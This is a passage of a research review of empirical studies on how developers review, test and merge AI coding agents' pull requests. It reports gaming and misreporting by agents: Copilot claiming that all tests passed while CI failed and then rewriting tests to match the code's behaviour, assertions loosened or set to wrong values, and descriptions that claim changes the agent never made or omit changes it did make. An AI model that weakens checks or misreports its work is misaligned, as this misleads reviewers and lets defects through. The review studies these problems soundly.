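| Checks succeeded | 43.1% | 51.2% |
| Checks failed | 20.0% | 16.5% |
| No checks ran | 19.1% | 11.2% |

Peripheral developers merged about a fifth of their agents' pull requests without any checks and another fifth with failed checks. Core developers did both less often. About a fifth of each group's pull requests fall into none of the three outcomes, and Cynthia and colleagues don't explain why.

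Some of the failures may be harmless. The study counts a result as a failure unless every check succeeded, but a check on GitHub can also end as skipped or neutral. Cynthia and colleagues acknowledge that a failing test may be unrelated to the change. A project may also have no CI. The study has no human-written pull requests for comparison, so it can't show that developers are laxer with agents' work than with their own.

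The filter for this sample kept only merged pull requests where the developer who assigned the task also merged the result, which was 93% of them (6,337 of 6,819). Unlike Yoshioka and colleagues' count of self-merges, this figure includes Copilot, so it is closer to how often people approve work they requested themselves. It may be somewhat high for developers in general, because Cynthia and colleagues excluded anyone who had used agents in more than one repository.

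CI results are little help in detecting weakened assertions, because a pull request that passes CI by loosening a failing test counts as a success.

In one of the study's examples, a peripheral developer asked Copilot to migrate a set of user-interface tests in Microsoft's Fluent UI project. CI failed, Copilot reported that it had fixed the problem and that all tests passed, and CI failed again. After further attempts, Copilot changed the tests to match how the component behaved, and the developer merged the pull request with two integration checks still failing. Cynthia and colleagues don't say whether this change was the right repair for a migrated test or turned a bug into the expected result, like the copied 108 in the invoice example.

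### Comments on tests and production code

Research on how people review tests predates coding agents. For *When Testing Meets Code Review*, Spadini and colleagues (2018) analysed more than 300,000 code reviews from Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt, and interviewed 12 developers. These three large projects used Gerrit, a platform built around mandatory review before a change is merged.

*Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeats Spadini and colleagues' analysis on GitHub and summarises the original results. Spadini and colleagues found that test files were no less prone to defects than production files, but reviewers discussed them much less when a change included both. The interviewed developers said they lacked context, found it hard to move between a test and the code it tests, and had little time. They often had to download the code to understand what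 a test did.

For the replication, Sun and colleagues chose Pandas, Moby, Spark, Flink, VSCode and TensorFlow, six heavily used projects that are each written mainly in a different language. From 213,511 pull requests, they kept the 68,892 that changed production or test files and had at least one comment by a human other than the author. They compared the odds of a production file receiving a comment with the odds for a test file.

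| | Gerrit | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio, production and test files in the same change | 1.90 | 1.54 |
| Odds ratio, production and test files in separate changes | 0.86 | 1.05 |
| Comments per production file, same change | 3.00 | 1.54 |
| Comments per test file, same change | 1.27 | 0.86 |

Reviewers on GitHub split their attention more evenly between production and test files, but give less of it overall. In pull requests that changed both kinds of file, they commented on 35.9% of production files and 26.7% of test files. When a pull request changed only one kind, the shares were almost equal, at 39.3% and 38.1%. Reviewers therefore comment less on tests when they also have production code to review in the same pull request, but they don't seem to avoid tests in general.

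In Dipongkor and colleagues' sample, 81% of the agent pull requests that changed test files also changed production code. An agent that weakens an assertion to get its own code through CI would make both changes in the same pull request.

The 26.7% is also higher than the share for all test files would be, because Sun and colleagues left out pull requests with no reviewer comments. It is an average across projects that differ widely. In VSCode, test files received only 236 of 24,796 reviewer comments, about 1%. In TensorFlow, reviewers were slightly more likely to comment on a test file than on a production file in the same pull request.

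### After GitHub Actions

Sun and colleagues also asked whether automated checks make people pay less attention to tests. The six projects adopted GitHub Actions, GitHub's own CI service, between August 2019 and August 2023. For each project, the study compares twelve 30-day periods before adoption with twelve after it, leaving out the 15 days on either side. It uses a regression to check whether comments on tests changed abruptly at adoption, beyond any existing trend.

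After adoption, the median share of a pull request's changed test files that received a comment was zero, as was the median number of comments per changed test file. This means that nobody commented on any test file in at least half of the pull requests that changed tests.

Comments on tests dropped significantly at the time of adoption in only two projects, Pandas and Spark (p < 0.001), and continued to decline in Spark. In Flink, VSCode and TensorFlow, the medians were already at or near zero, so they had little or no room to fall.

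It is similarly uncertain whether the balance between production and test files changed at adoption. Across all six projects, Sun and colleagues found no significant shift in the odds ratio (p = 0.537). When they excluded VSCode because its reviewers behave so differently, the ratio rose by about 39% in favour of production files (p = 0.007). They report both results, but the second is weak evidence because it depends on excluding one of only six projects.

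Sun and colleagues suggest that reviewers in Pandas and Spark began to trust the automated checks instead of their own reading. This is plausible, but many projects moved to GitHub Actions from an older CI service, so a project may have automated its tests before adopting Actions. Pandas and Spark also adopted it only about three months apart in 2019, so another change in those projects around that time could have caused the same drop.

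### What reviewers write about tests

Sun and colleagues sorted 770 comments on test files to see what reviewers discuss. Half the comments came from the year before each project adopted Actions, and half from the year after.

| Topic of comment on test files | Gerrit | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Improving code that already works | 35% | 54.8% |
| Understanding the change | 32% | 20.4% |
| Social, such as approval or thanks | 11% | 8.6% |
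| Defects in the test | 9% | 5.5% |
| Sharing knowledge | 4% | 4.2% |

Only about 42 of the 770 comments are in the defect category, where one would expect to find comments on invalid assertions. Two-thirds of these defect comments date from before Actions. But the overall mix of topics did not change significantly (p = 0.184), so the decline in comments about defects could be due to chance.

Comments about weak assertions may also appear under other headings. Sun and colleagues quote a reviewer who suggests making a test more specific by using `EXPECT_EQ`, which requires an exact value. A reviewer of the loosened invoice test ought to make the same request. Sun and colleagues classify the comment under understanding because the reviewer phrased it as a tentative question, and they classify comments about gaps in test coverage as improvements. The table therefore can't show how often reviewers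 ask for a stricter check.

Such comments are hard to sort. The two people who sorted them at first agreed on 50.7% of a trial set of 70 comments, and on 77.0% after six rounds of discussion.

Judging by their first comments, reviewers mostly begin with production code. In 6,166 pull requests that changed both production and test files, 25.7% of first comments were on a test file. The share was almost the same before Actions (25.4%) as after (26.0%). First comments were more likely to be on production files when changes to production code were large.

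However, test files received about 24% of all comments on pull requests that changed both kinds of file. First comments are distributed much like comments in general, so the result adds little to the finding that test files receive fewer comments. Reviewers may also read files in one order and comment on them in another. Sun and colleagues cite research in which a file's position on the screen affected how reviewers treated it, so part of the pattern may depend on how GitHub arranges the files.

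Spadini and colleagues' study of Gerrit is from 2018, and Sun and colleagues' before-and-after comparison of how often reviewers comment on tests ends in 2024, before the first pull request in AIDev-pop. Neither study isolates agents' pull requests. Reviewers may be more suspicious of agents' tests than of colleagues' tests, or may care less about agents' tests because there are so many.

### Comments on agents' pull requests

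Cynthia and colleagues found comments on specific lines of code in 1,501 of 6,819 merged pull requests by agents (22%). They sorted a sample of 340 comments by topic but had no category for tests. How easy the code would be to maintain was the topic of 53% of core developers' comments and 59% of peripheral developers'. Problems with what the code does came up in 25% and 18%, respectively.

It is less clear whether agents' pull requests get more or fewer comments than people's. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues counted more comments on agents' pull requests and interpreted this as more active engagement by reviewers. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a nearly opposite result from Khelifi and colleagues, who found that people intervened in a smaller share of agents' pull requests and that the median pull request had no inline comments, whether an agent or a person wrote it.

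A few heavily discussed pull requests can raise the average number of comments even when most receive none. Comment counts are also an imperfect measure of reviewer attention. Bots and service accounts wrote 64% of the raw comments in Soualhi and Suleiman's AIDev sample and 68% in MOSAIC-3M. Other comments are instructions to the agent, such as asking Copilot to try again.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* measures how often a comment names something in the repository that the pull request didn't change, such as an existing function or file. This gives more specific evidence of what reviewers were considering. To judge whether a test should now expect an invoice total of 108, for example, a reviewer might need to know that a settings file outside the diff still gives the tax rate as 7%.

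The study uses a program that extracts names from each comment and looks them up in the repository as it stood before the change. Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5% named an existing item outside the change. In one, the agent had edited `swapParent.ts`, and the reviewer told it to use `rootedParentOf`, a function defined in a file the pull request didn't change. When the program looked up the same names in unrelated repositories of similar size, only 1.1% to 1.4% of comments matched, so coincidence explains little of the result.

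After accounting for the program's errors, the true share of comments that refer to existing code outside the change is probably higher, at roughly one in ten. In a check of 600 comments, the program found an estimated 59% of the real references in comments on agents' pull requests, and about 82% of the references it flagged were correct.

Such references are more common in larger repositories. Their odds rise by a factor of about 1.4 with each tenfold increase in the number of code files, for both agents' and people's pull requests. In the preplanned comparison, the rise was slightly steeper for agents (a ratio of 1.15), but the ratio was 0.99 after adjusting for the month and which agent wrote the pull request. There is therefore no robust sign that reviewers give agents more of this knowledge than they give people.

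The study doesn't separate comments on test files from comments on production files. It also covers only pull requests with at least one comment on a line of code, so it provides no evidence about the many that were merged without any discussion.

### Descriptions that misstate the diff

A reviewer short of time may read the agent's description and skim the diff. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) measures how well the description matches the diff in 23,247 closed pull requests from AIDev-pop.

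Their score compares the description's length with the size of the change, its wording with the type of task, and the kinds of file it mentions with the kinds that changed. The third comparison has the most weight and can detect a description that claims new tests when the diff contains no test file. Two people also judged 600 pull requests by hand, with strong agreement (kappa 0.892). In this set, 74% of the pull requests that the score flagged were misdescribed, but it flagged only 55% of the misdescribed ones.

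The score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. The share was 8.7% for Copilot, 4.5% for Cursor and below 1% for the other three agents. Only 28.3% of the flagged pull requests merged, compared with 80.0% of the rest.

Much of the gap in merge rates between flagged and unflagged pull requests comes from Copilot, so the gap doesn't by itself show that reviewers are good at spotting false descriptions. Copilot wrote 234 of the flagged pull requests, and only 8 of those merged. For the other four agents together, the merge rate calculated from the published figures is about 62% for flagged pull requests and a little over 82% for unflagged ones.

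Copilot's results may arise because it opens a pull request before it has edited anything. A session that stops early can leave a description of planned work and an empty diff, and a maintainer can close that pull request without reading any code. Gong and colleagues found that 74% of Copilot's misdescribed pull requests had descriptions of changes that weren't there, and they advise reviewers to check first that the diff isn't empty.

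For weakened tests, descriptions that omit changes matter more than descriptions that invent them. Gong and colleagues read 432 partly or wholly misdescribed pull requests and found that 45.4% claimed changes the agent hadn't made, while 22.0% left out significant changes it had made. They don't report merge rates by type. Reviewers may well notice when a described change is missing more easily than when a change isn't described, but these data don't show whether they do.

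The score would also miss the most worrying kind of description. If an agent loosens the invoice assertion and writes "Update invoice test to match new totals", the description omits that the test now accepts any total. It would still do well on every comparison, because it mentions a test, the diff changes a test file, and its length is reasonable for a small edit.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) measured how similar pull request descriptions and diffs were in wording and meaning, and found that agents' descriptions generally matched their code well in meaning. But a description can be on the right topic and still omit the one fact a reviewer needs. Gong and colleagues found that a language model that scores similarity of meaning was poor at detecting misdescribed pull requests. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.150, compared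 with 0.630 for their own measure.

### Comments as a measure of reading

Nearly all of these studies infer attention from what reviewers write, because GitHub's public records don't show what they read. This method misses reviewers who read a test, find it acceptable and don't comment. Sun and colleagues note that reviewers on GitHub often leave no comment on code that satisfies them. A well-written test may therefore receive fewer comments than a poor one, even if both get the same attention.

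Reviewers can also act without commenting. Cynthia and colleagues report that developers added their own commits to about a quarter of the agents' merged pull requests. A developer who uses such a commit to restore the strict invoice assertion has reviewed the test thoroughly, but a count of comments would not include that review.

Rejected pull requests can also receive little discussion. Of the 480 rejected performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, 37% closed within 24 hours without any human comments. In Gong and colleagues' data, misdescribed pull requests merged far less often than others, yet they received fewer comments on average (0.37 compared with 0.64).

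Comment counts can also overstate attention. "Nit: indent" on a test file counts as much as a question about whether the expected total of 107 is right. A reviewer can correct an assertion's spacing without considering which wrong results the assertion would let through.

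## Whether the strength of the tests affects merging

Stricter tests seem to make an agent's pull request only slightly more likely to be merged, if at all. Banik and colleagues found that pull requests with the most varied checks had 28% higher odds of merging than those with weak ones, after adjusting for size, agent and other differences. Qi and colleagues found no link between the kind of test and whether a performance fix was merged. Neither study measured how maintainers respond when an agent makes an existing test less strict.

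### Eight kinds of check

AIDev stores a separate patch (diff) for every file in every commit. Agents often edit the same test file in several commits, so Banik and colleagues combined each test file's patches within a pull request. This reduced 103,976 patches to 86,156, one per test file per pull request. A program then searched the added lines for the assertion patterns of common testing tools and put each combined patch in one of eight categories. The examples below apply the categories to the invoice program.

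| Category | What the added lines contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| W1 (weak) | No assertion | `invoice.total()` |
| W2 (weak) | Only checks that something exists | `assert invoice.total() is not None` |
| W3 (weak) | Only true-or-false checks that compare no value | `assertTrue(invoice.is_valid())` |
| W4 (weak) | Only checks that the code called a mock, a stand-in for another component | `tax_service.assert_called_once()` |
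| W5 (weak) | Only comparisons with a stored snapshot of earlier output | `expect(invoice).toMatchSnapshot()` |
| S1 (strong) | A comparison with a specific value | `assert invoice.total() == 107` |
| S2 (strong) | A check for an error, a type or an item in a collection | `with pytest.raises(ValueError):` |
| S3 (strong) | Two or more different kinds of strong check | The S1 and S2 examples in one file |

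Two of the researchers independently labelled 384 patches, agreed well (kappa 0.77), and settled their disagreements by discussion. The program's category matched the human label in 86.7% of the patches, which is good for a method based on text patterns. Some of the remaining errors must confuse one weak category with another, which doesn't affect their combined total. S3 depends on variety, so a file with fifty exact comparisons and nothing else stays in S1.

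### What the 80.2% figure includes

By this method, 80.2% of the patches have weak oracle signals or none. S1 accounts for 11.3% and S3 for 5.7%, which leaves about 3% for S2. Counting mock and snapshot checks as strong would change the 80.2% figure by less than one percentage point, so nearly all the patches in that group have an existence check, a true-or-false check or no assertion.

It would be wrong to conclude that four in five of the agents' tests check almost nothing. The program reads only added lines. Suppose an agent makes the currency a required setting and updates the invoice test to match:

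```diff
-    invoice = Invoice(net=100)
+    invoice = Invoice(net=100, currency="EUR")
     assert invoice.total() == 107
```

The test is as strict as before, but the one added line contains no assertion, so the patch falls into W1. The same happens when an agent renames a function or edits a helper. Banik and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report newly created files separately, because the patch for a new file contains the whole file and can't leave out earlier assertions.

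Strong checks are more common in new files, but their share ranges from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. New files have no existing assertions, so those can't explain why 82% of Codex's new test files count as weak. Some of those files may not be tests at all, since the filter accepts any source-code file in a test folder, including helpers. A few projects could also have a large effect on the figures. In Dautovi and Wu's sample of AIDev-pop, one repository supplied 24.8% of the agents' pull requests. Qi and colleagues found that most of the test files Codex touched in its performance fixes were regenerated "golden files", which store expected output, in Mochi, a programming-language project. If a project stores golden files as source code in a test folder, the filter would count them as tests without assertions. Nobody seems to have checked how much this lowers Codex's figure.

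The share of patches with strong checks also varies somewhat by task, at 18.2% for new features, 25.6% for bug fixes and 24.9% for testing tasks. The categories don't capture some tests that have no explicit assertion but still fail if the program crashes or takes too long.

### Studies that read whole tests

Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) report a very different figure in *Beyond Test Presence*. They retrieved complete Python test files from pull requests and classed 85.37% of the assertions in agents' files as strong, compared with 88.1% in people's.

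This is consistent with the 80.2% figure because the two studies count different things. Jhanglani and colleagues count assertions, so a file without any doesn't add to their count of weak ones. They also analyze whole files, which include assertions that people wrote before the agent made its changes. Their definition of a strong assertion is also broader. It includes `assertTrue(is_valid(x))`, which would be a weak true-or-false check in the eight categories above.

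The small gap they found between agents and people in strong assertions is uncertain, because they couldn't classify 11.58% of the agents' assertions, against 1.46% of people's, and that difference is larger than the gap itself. Their program looks for function calls such as `self.assertEquals(...)`, so it would apparently skip plain `assert` statements like the one in the invoice test, which are common in Python.

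In Milanese and colleagues' Java data, tests added in agent-supported pull requests contained an oracle more often than tests that people added (odds ratio 1.71). Agent-supported pull requests that modified tests also added assertions more often (odds ratio 1.31). *Testing with AI Agents* (2026) found that AI-written tests were slightly longer than human-written ones, with a median of 12 lines compared with 11, and that human-written tests more often had only one assertion.

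Banik and colleagues suggest that agents write the structure of a test more reliably than the check. The Java results make it doubtful that people do better. However, reviewers may have rejected or improved the tests that checked the least before those pull requests merged.

### The reversal in merge rates

Banik and colleagues classified each pull request by the highest category any of its test files reached. Pull requests that reached S3 merged 59.7% of the time, compared with 72.6% for those with only weak checks, an odds ratio of about 0.56. Taken alone, these rates would mean that maintainers prefer weak tests.

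However, the S3 pull requests add 4.2 times as much code, receive 2.4 times as many reviews and comments, and go to repositories with 3.8 times as many stars. Part of the link with size is automatic, because a pull request with ten test files has ten chances to reach the top category. Codex is also among the agents with weaker checks, and its pull requests merge most often, so the weak group probably contains many small changes that Codex's users merged themselves.

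The order reverses in some narrower comparisons. Claude Code's S3 pull requests merged 62% of the time and its weak ones 52%. For Copilot the rates were 49% and 44%, and for testing tasks by all agents 81% and 77%. (The two agents' rates are lower than those of Haque and colleagues, probably because they count open pull requests as unmerged.)

A logistic regression that adjusts for agent, size, stars, task type and programming language gives S3 an odds ratio of 1.28 for merging (p < 0.001). If 72.6% of pull requests with weak checks merge, about 77% of otherwise similar ones in S3 would. This five-point advantage is modest, and the estimate depends on having adjusted for the right variables.

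### What the adjustment can show about reviewers

Banik and colleagues write that S3 oracles "significantly increase the likelihood of merge". Their regression supports the weaker claim that, among pull requests with the same values on five measured characteristics, merged ones contain varied checks more often than unmerged ones, but it can't show that a reviewer noticed the checks.

A developer who gives an agent careful instructions may get both better tests and better code. Strong tests may also result from the review, because the study joins patches from every commit and so includes tests that the agent added after a reviewer asked for them. A pull request that nobody responds to never gets these extra tests and usually doesn't merge, so the reviewer's interest could explain both the strong tests and the merge.

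A repository's star count may be a poor proxy for how the project treats agents. In Qi and colleagues' regression, higher star counts were associated with much lower odds of a merge (odds ratio 0.58 per logarithmic unit). The association disappeared (0.98) when they added the share of earlier agent pull requests that the repository had merged, along with other features of the agent and the change. Banik and colleagues include stars in their model but not this merge history, so part of the 1.28 estimate could reflect projects that both insist on good tests and welcome agents. The bias could also go the other way if projects with strict tests reject more agent pull requests.

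Even if stronger tests made a pull request more likely to be merged, that wouldn't show why reviewers merged it. An agent that writes exact checks may find and fix its own bugs before anyone looks at the pull request. A maintainer could then merge it because the code works and CI passes, without opening the test file.

Qi and colleagues read the tests in each performance fix and sorted the fixes into four groups. Among closed fixes, the merge rate was 51% for those with a performance test or benchmark, 54% for those that changed only functional tests, 60% for those that only adapted existing tests to the new code, and 58% for those that changed no tests. These differences are consistent with chance (p = 0.53). After adjustment, the odds ratio for every group lies between 0.95 and 1.22, so a sample of 1,102 fixes could easily miss an effect as small as Banik's. The result does count against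 a large preference for stronger evidence.

### Approval of agents' and people's pull requests

Much of what decides whether a pull request is merged has little to do with its tests. Qi and colleagues collected the pull requests opened from January to June 2025 in five repositories that receive many from both agents and people. Almost all the pull requests from agents are Devin's. Qi and colleagues made the same comparison for 358 closed performance fixes from an earlier release of AIDev.

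| | All pull requests, agents (1,059) / people (953) | Performance fixes, agents / people |
|---|---|---|
| Another account reviewed or commented | 89% / 95% | 52% / 59% |
| Another account approved | 35% / 53% | 24% / 41% |
| Merged, among those approved | 95% / 96% | 95% / 94% |
| Merged, among those not approved | 12% / 61% | not reported |
| Merged overall | 41% / 80% | 40% / 79% |

Approved pull requests almost always merge, whether an agent or a person wrote them. Agents get fewer approvals than people, and their unapproved pull requests rarely merge. People's unapproved pull requests often merge, and in 88% of those cases the author merged them. If only merges by someone other than the author count, the merge rates are 39% for agents and 35% for people. These similar rates don't mean that reviewers like both equally, because people who can merge their own work have less need for someone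 else to do it.

The high review rate is also misleading. In one of the five repositories, crewAI, 220 of the 283 agent pull requests have a comment from a maintainer's account stating that a crew of AI agents wrote the review. In 162 of them, it is the only comment from another account.

In an unusual crewAI case, Devin and a developer proposed the same change, but only the developer's was merged. Devin opened a pull request to delete two lines that, by its account, duplicated results in the model's prompt. The automated comment arrived two minutes later, nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it after eight days. Four weeks later a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. The developer may have explained the problem to colleagues elsewhere, so the difference needn't reflect prejudice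 against agents. But it can't come from the code, and someone running a regression on merge outcomes could easily mistake such differences for effects of the tests.

### Tests that pass without the fix

A more direct way to judge a test is to run it on the unfixed code. Qi and colleagues tried this with 30 merged performance fixes that changed tests, choosing ones they could build and measure. The tests could run on the unfixed code in 28 cases and passed in 17 of them, so in those 17 cases they would have passed whether or not the agent had fixed anything.

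A performance fix is supposed to make the program faster without changing its results, so an ordinary functional test should pass both before and after. Such a test can still catch an agent that breaks something while making the code faster. The 17 out of 28 means that the tests provide no evidence of the claimed speed-up. The same result would be a much more serious failing for bug fixes.

Tests aimed at speed didn't do much better. Only 2 of the 30 fixes had tests that failed on the old code for a performance reason. In another fix from the larger dataset, Copilot added a test that gives a function 100 milliseconds to process 100 file paths. The old code took about 41 microseconds, so it would have passed even if it had been 2,000 times slower.

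The tests also missed problems. Nine of the 30 merged fixes brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions didn't mention, and in ten of these the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was meant to handle. In one, a faster search missed a key if the keys were inserted in descending order. None of the pull requests' own tests contained the inputs that exposed these changes. The 30 fixes were a convenience sample, so the counts aren't estimates for agents in general.

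*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (Leith, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Leith studied Extractor, a tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote over several weeks, usually adding tests without being asked. For each sampled test, he restored the production files to their state before the commit that introduced the test, then reran the test. Of 298 tests, 96.6% failed, as they should. The rates were 97.7% for Django and 95.4% for Pandas, two established projects with mostly human-written tests.

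Leith excluded tests that should pass on both versions, which are common in performance fixes, so his 96.6% and the 17 out of 28 measure different things. Restoring old code also can't always show whether a test is strong. If a commit introduces a function, a test that calls it will fail on the old version however weak its assertion is. Leith therefore also inserted small artificial faults into the lines each commit had changed. The tests caught far fewer of these, but Claude's did no worse than people's, at 53.2% for Extractor, 48.0% for Django and 45.0% for Pandas.

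Most of the tests that missed the restored code had an assertion that passes under both the old and the new behaviour. For example, an invoice for goods worth 0 has a total of 0 whether the tax rate is 7% or 8%, so the check `== 0` can't detect a wrong rate, even though it would count as strong in the eight categories. Extractor is a single project written by a newer model than any in AIDev-pop, and the study has no data on merge decisions. Still, the study suggests that findings about tests from 2025 may be too pessimistic for current agents.

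### Whether agents' tests run the new code

Dipongkor and colleagues used a less demanding criterion, whether the tests execute the agent's new lines at all. They ran each project's tests with and without the agent's test changes for 64 Java and 605 Python pull requests that changed both code and tests. All had merged.

| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| New lines executed without the agent's test changes | 70.5% | 24.8% |
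| New lines executed with them | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Pull requests with any gain | 35.9% (23 of 64) | 22.5% (136 of 605) |

The Java figure is low partly because the existing tests already executed every new line in 42.2% of cases, so coverage could not rise. That percentage matches 27 of all 64 pull requests. If the researchers counted this way, agents' tests raised coverage in 23 of the 37 cases where they could.

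Among the Python pull requests without a gain, existing tests already covered everything in only about 8%. In 74.8%, the agent had added new tests without increasing the share of its own lines that the tests executed. Dipongkor and colleagues say the reason is unknown. Some of the tests may exercise other parts of the program, and others may not have run properly in the researchers' environment.

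Human-authored pull requests may test their production changes no more thoroughly than agent-supported ones. Milanese and colleagues found no difference in coverage of these changes between the two groups in the 95 Java repositories they could build. Among pull requests that changed only tests, agent-supported ones covered 11.1 percentage points less of the classes they exercised, but this result comes from just 11 repositories.

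Coverage also doesn't measure what a test checks. A bug fix often changes lines that existing tests already execute, so a strict new assertion can catch the bug's return without adding coverage. This may be why only 8 of 29 Java bug fixes raised coverage, compared with 14 of 17 new features. Loosening the invoice assertion to `is not None` would leave coverage unchanged, because the test would still run the same lines.

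### Weak new tests and weakened old ones

A new test that only checks `is not None` adds little protection, but an agent that replaces `== 107` with `is not None` in an existing test removes protection the project already had. Both edits add the same line, so a method based only on added lines puts them in the same category. The table applies the eight categories to five possible edits.

| Edit by the agent | Category of the added lines | Protection against wrong totals |
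|---|---|---|
| Adds a new test that checks `is not None` | W2 (weak) | Rises very little |
| Replaces `== 107` with `is not None` in the old test | W2 (weak) | Falls |
| Replaces `== 107` with `== 108` to match a bug | S1 (strong) | Falls, and a correct repair would now fail the test |
| Adds a currency to the old test and keeps `== 107` | W1 (weak) | Stays the same |
| Deletes `== 107` and adds a line that only calls `total()` | W1 (weak) | Falls |

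The 80.2% therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents weaken tests, even as an upper limit, because an edit that copies a wrong value counts as strong. Each pull request is also scored by its best file, so one that loosens the invoice test but adds a strict test in a different file counts as strong. Even within one file, an exact check that the agent adds in one commit and removes in the next still counts, because the joined patches include every line the agent added.

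A weak new test also usually does less practical harm than a weakened assertion in an existing test. Maintainers often merge agents' production code without any new tests, so a weak one usually leaves them no worse off, though it may give them false confidence. A weakened assertion can let through later mistakes by anyone on the project. If someone drops the tax from the total a year later, the test that would have failed now passes.

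To tell the two apart, a researcher has to compare the removed lines with the added ones and find out whether the requirements changed. Even then, they will miss tests that lose their value without being edited. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which coding agents, working from test failures, could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed without checking the updated behaviour.

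## Why reviewers reject or revise agents' pull requests

A pull request closing without a merge is weak evidence that a reviewer found a defect in it. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected agent pull requests by hand for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* and found a clear failure by the agent in 35.7% of them. None of the main studies of rejections has a category for weakened assertions or special-cased code. Reviewers do get some tests changed before a merge, but the published examples mostly involve missing tests.

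### Rejections with and without a visible reason

Peralta and colleagues started with 11,048 closed agent pull requests from AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars. They removed 1,249 that only bots had reviewed. Of the remaining 9,799, 6,179 had merged. They then sampled 353 rejected and 364 merged pull requests, keeping the mix of agents close to that of the full set. Two people independently coded each pull request and agreed well on the rejections (kappa about 0.90).

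| Agent | Rejected pull requests read | Agent failure | Workflow | No visible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 8 | 12.5% | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| Codex | 113 | 47.8% | 16.8% | 35.4% |
| Copilot | 57 | 33.3% | 29.8% | 36.8% |
| Cursor | 22 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 27.3% |
| Devin | 153 | 24.2% | 45.1% | 30.7% |
| All five | 353 | 35.7% | 31.2% | 33.1% |

"Agent failure" means that a check or test failed, or that a reviewer wrote that the change didn't work. CI can report failed checks and tests without a reviewer, so a person probably visibly identified a technical fault in well under 35.7% of rejections. The workflow group includes duplicates, changes that another pull request had replaced, inactive pull requests, experiments and submissions to the wrong place.

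Peralta and colleagues call the 9,799 pull requests human-reviewed, but they report that the rejections without a visible reason had neither comments nor CI failures, so nothing on GitHub shows that anyone had read those changes. Other rejections have no recorded reason despite plenty of discussion. For example, a Copilot pull request in Microsoft's .NET Aspire project closed unmerged after a long discussion, several commits and several CI runs.

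About 37% of the 9,799 closed pull requests were rejected. If the sample is representative, around 13 in every 100 closed pull requests were rejected with a visible technical failure. Counting every unexplained rejection as a hidden technical failure would raise that to about 25 in 100, which is surely too high.

Suppose an agent loosens the invoice assertion while adding discount codes, and the maintainer closes the pull request because a colleague's version merged first. The weakened test is never merged, even though nobody noticed it. Such closures lower the merge rate of both good and bad changes, so an estimate of how many weakened assertions get merged has to be compared with the overall merge rate.

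Unexplained rejections are common for people's pull requests too. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) examined 109 rejected pull requests from each of the five agents and 109 from people, all from AIDev-pop. It sorted them using a list of reasons from an earlier study of Claude Code, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025), and added new categories where needed. Reviewers had given no explicit feedback in 69.0% of the agents' rejections and 62.4% of the people's. Similarly, 59 of the 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests in the earlier study were closed without an explanation.

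These shares are about twice the 33.1% that Peralta and colleagues report. The difference may be partly because Nakashima and colleagues looked for reasons in the review discussion, whereas Peralta and colleagues also counted a failed check as a reason. The samples also differ, since one weights all agents equally and the other covers only more popular repositories.

Some of these pull requests were closed without a reviewer's verdict. Nakashima and colleagues describe contributors who opened a pull request and closed it themselves the same day, without any discussion. Experiments made up 2.9% of the agents' rejections, including one whose author wanted to see how Copilot would handle the task. In the Devin group, 32.1% were closed for inactivity, which is consistent with Devin's rule of automatically closing pull requests after seven inactive days.

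### Failing tests as a reason for rejection

Three other studies sort rejections into finer categories. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests of every kind from AIDev-pop, 562 of which were still accessible. For *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) read 326 unmerged bug fixes and found 12 reasons for not merging them. For *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) read 306 unmerged fixes from agents other than Codex and found 14 reasons.

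The table follows that order and combines some of the studies' smaller categories so that the rows are roughly comparable. The percentages in the first column are out of the 562 accessible pull requests.

| Main reason | All kinds of work, five agents | Bug fixes, five agents | Bug fixes, without Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, builds or deployment failed | 99 (17.6%) | 76 (23.3%) | 21 (6.9%) |
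| Change was incorrect or incomplete | 34 (6.0%) | 50 (15.3%) | 19 (6.2%) |
| Duplicate or replaced by another change | 142 (25.3%) | 72 (22.1%) | 18 (5.9%) |
| Inactive, not fully reviewed or unexplained | 228 (40.6%) | 76 (23.3%) | 204 (66.7%) |
| Other | 59 (10.5%) | 52 (16.0%) | 44 (14.4%) |
| Weakened assertion or special-cased code | No category | No category | No category |

All three lists mention tests mainly because they failed. Only Alam and colleagues count test failures separately from other failures, reporting 59 cases (18.1%) in which the change failed existing tests or caused new test failures. The first column's category also includes problems other than test failures. Ehsani and colleagues illustrate it by quoting a reviewer who told Copilot to fix the merge conflicts or close the pull request.

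Codex accounts for 50 of the 59 test failures. Without Codex, the share drops to 9 of 235, or 3.8%, which is closer to the 6.9% that Abujadallah and colleagues found for CI failures of any kind. The three studies' results on failing tests are therefore more similar than they look in the table, but their results on Codex do differ. Alam and colleagues attribute 55% of Codex's unmerged fixes to failing tests and list none as closed without a rationale, while Nakashima and colleagues found no feedback in 83% of its rejections. Bug fixes may differ from other work, but the raters also seem to have had different standards for what counts as a reason.

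The shares from Alam and colleagues are also rough because Devin is underrepresented in their sample. It wrote 32% of the unmerged fixes they sampled from but only 15% of the sample, a gap far too large for a random draw. Their breakdown by agent also contains errors. The reasons listed for Codex add up to 108 pull requests, although the stated total is 91. The row for test failures does add up correctly, to 59.

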